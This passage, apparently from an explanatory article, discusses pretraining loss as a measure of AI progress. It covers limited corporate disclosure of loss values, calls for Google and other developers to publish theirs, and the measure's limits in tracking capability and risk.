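Outsiders can use the record only if companies publish it. Measuring the loss requires the pretrained model and the probabilities it gives each token, and the leading companies sell access only to finished models. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one set of values, measured on private data, so nobody else can check them. Mowshowitz has called on Google and other developers to publish theirs. He argues that even figures that cannot be compared across companies are useful at first, because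 they show how each company's models are changing.

Pretraining loss is a very stable measure if testers keep the same text and count the error per byte, though it will eventually approach an unknown minimum. It is easy to interpret as quality of prediction but hard to interpret as ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Loss is relevant to risk as an early sign that companies are building on stronger base models, but it misses much of the danger that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can add.
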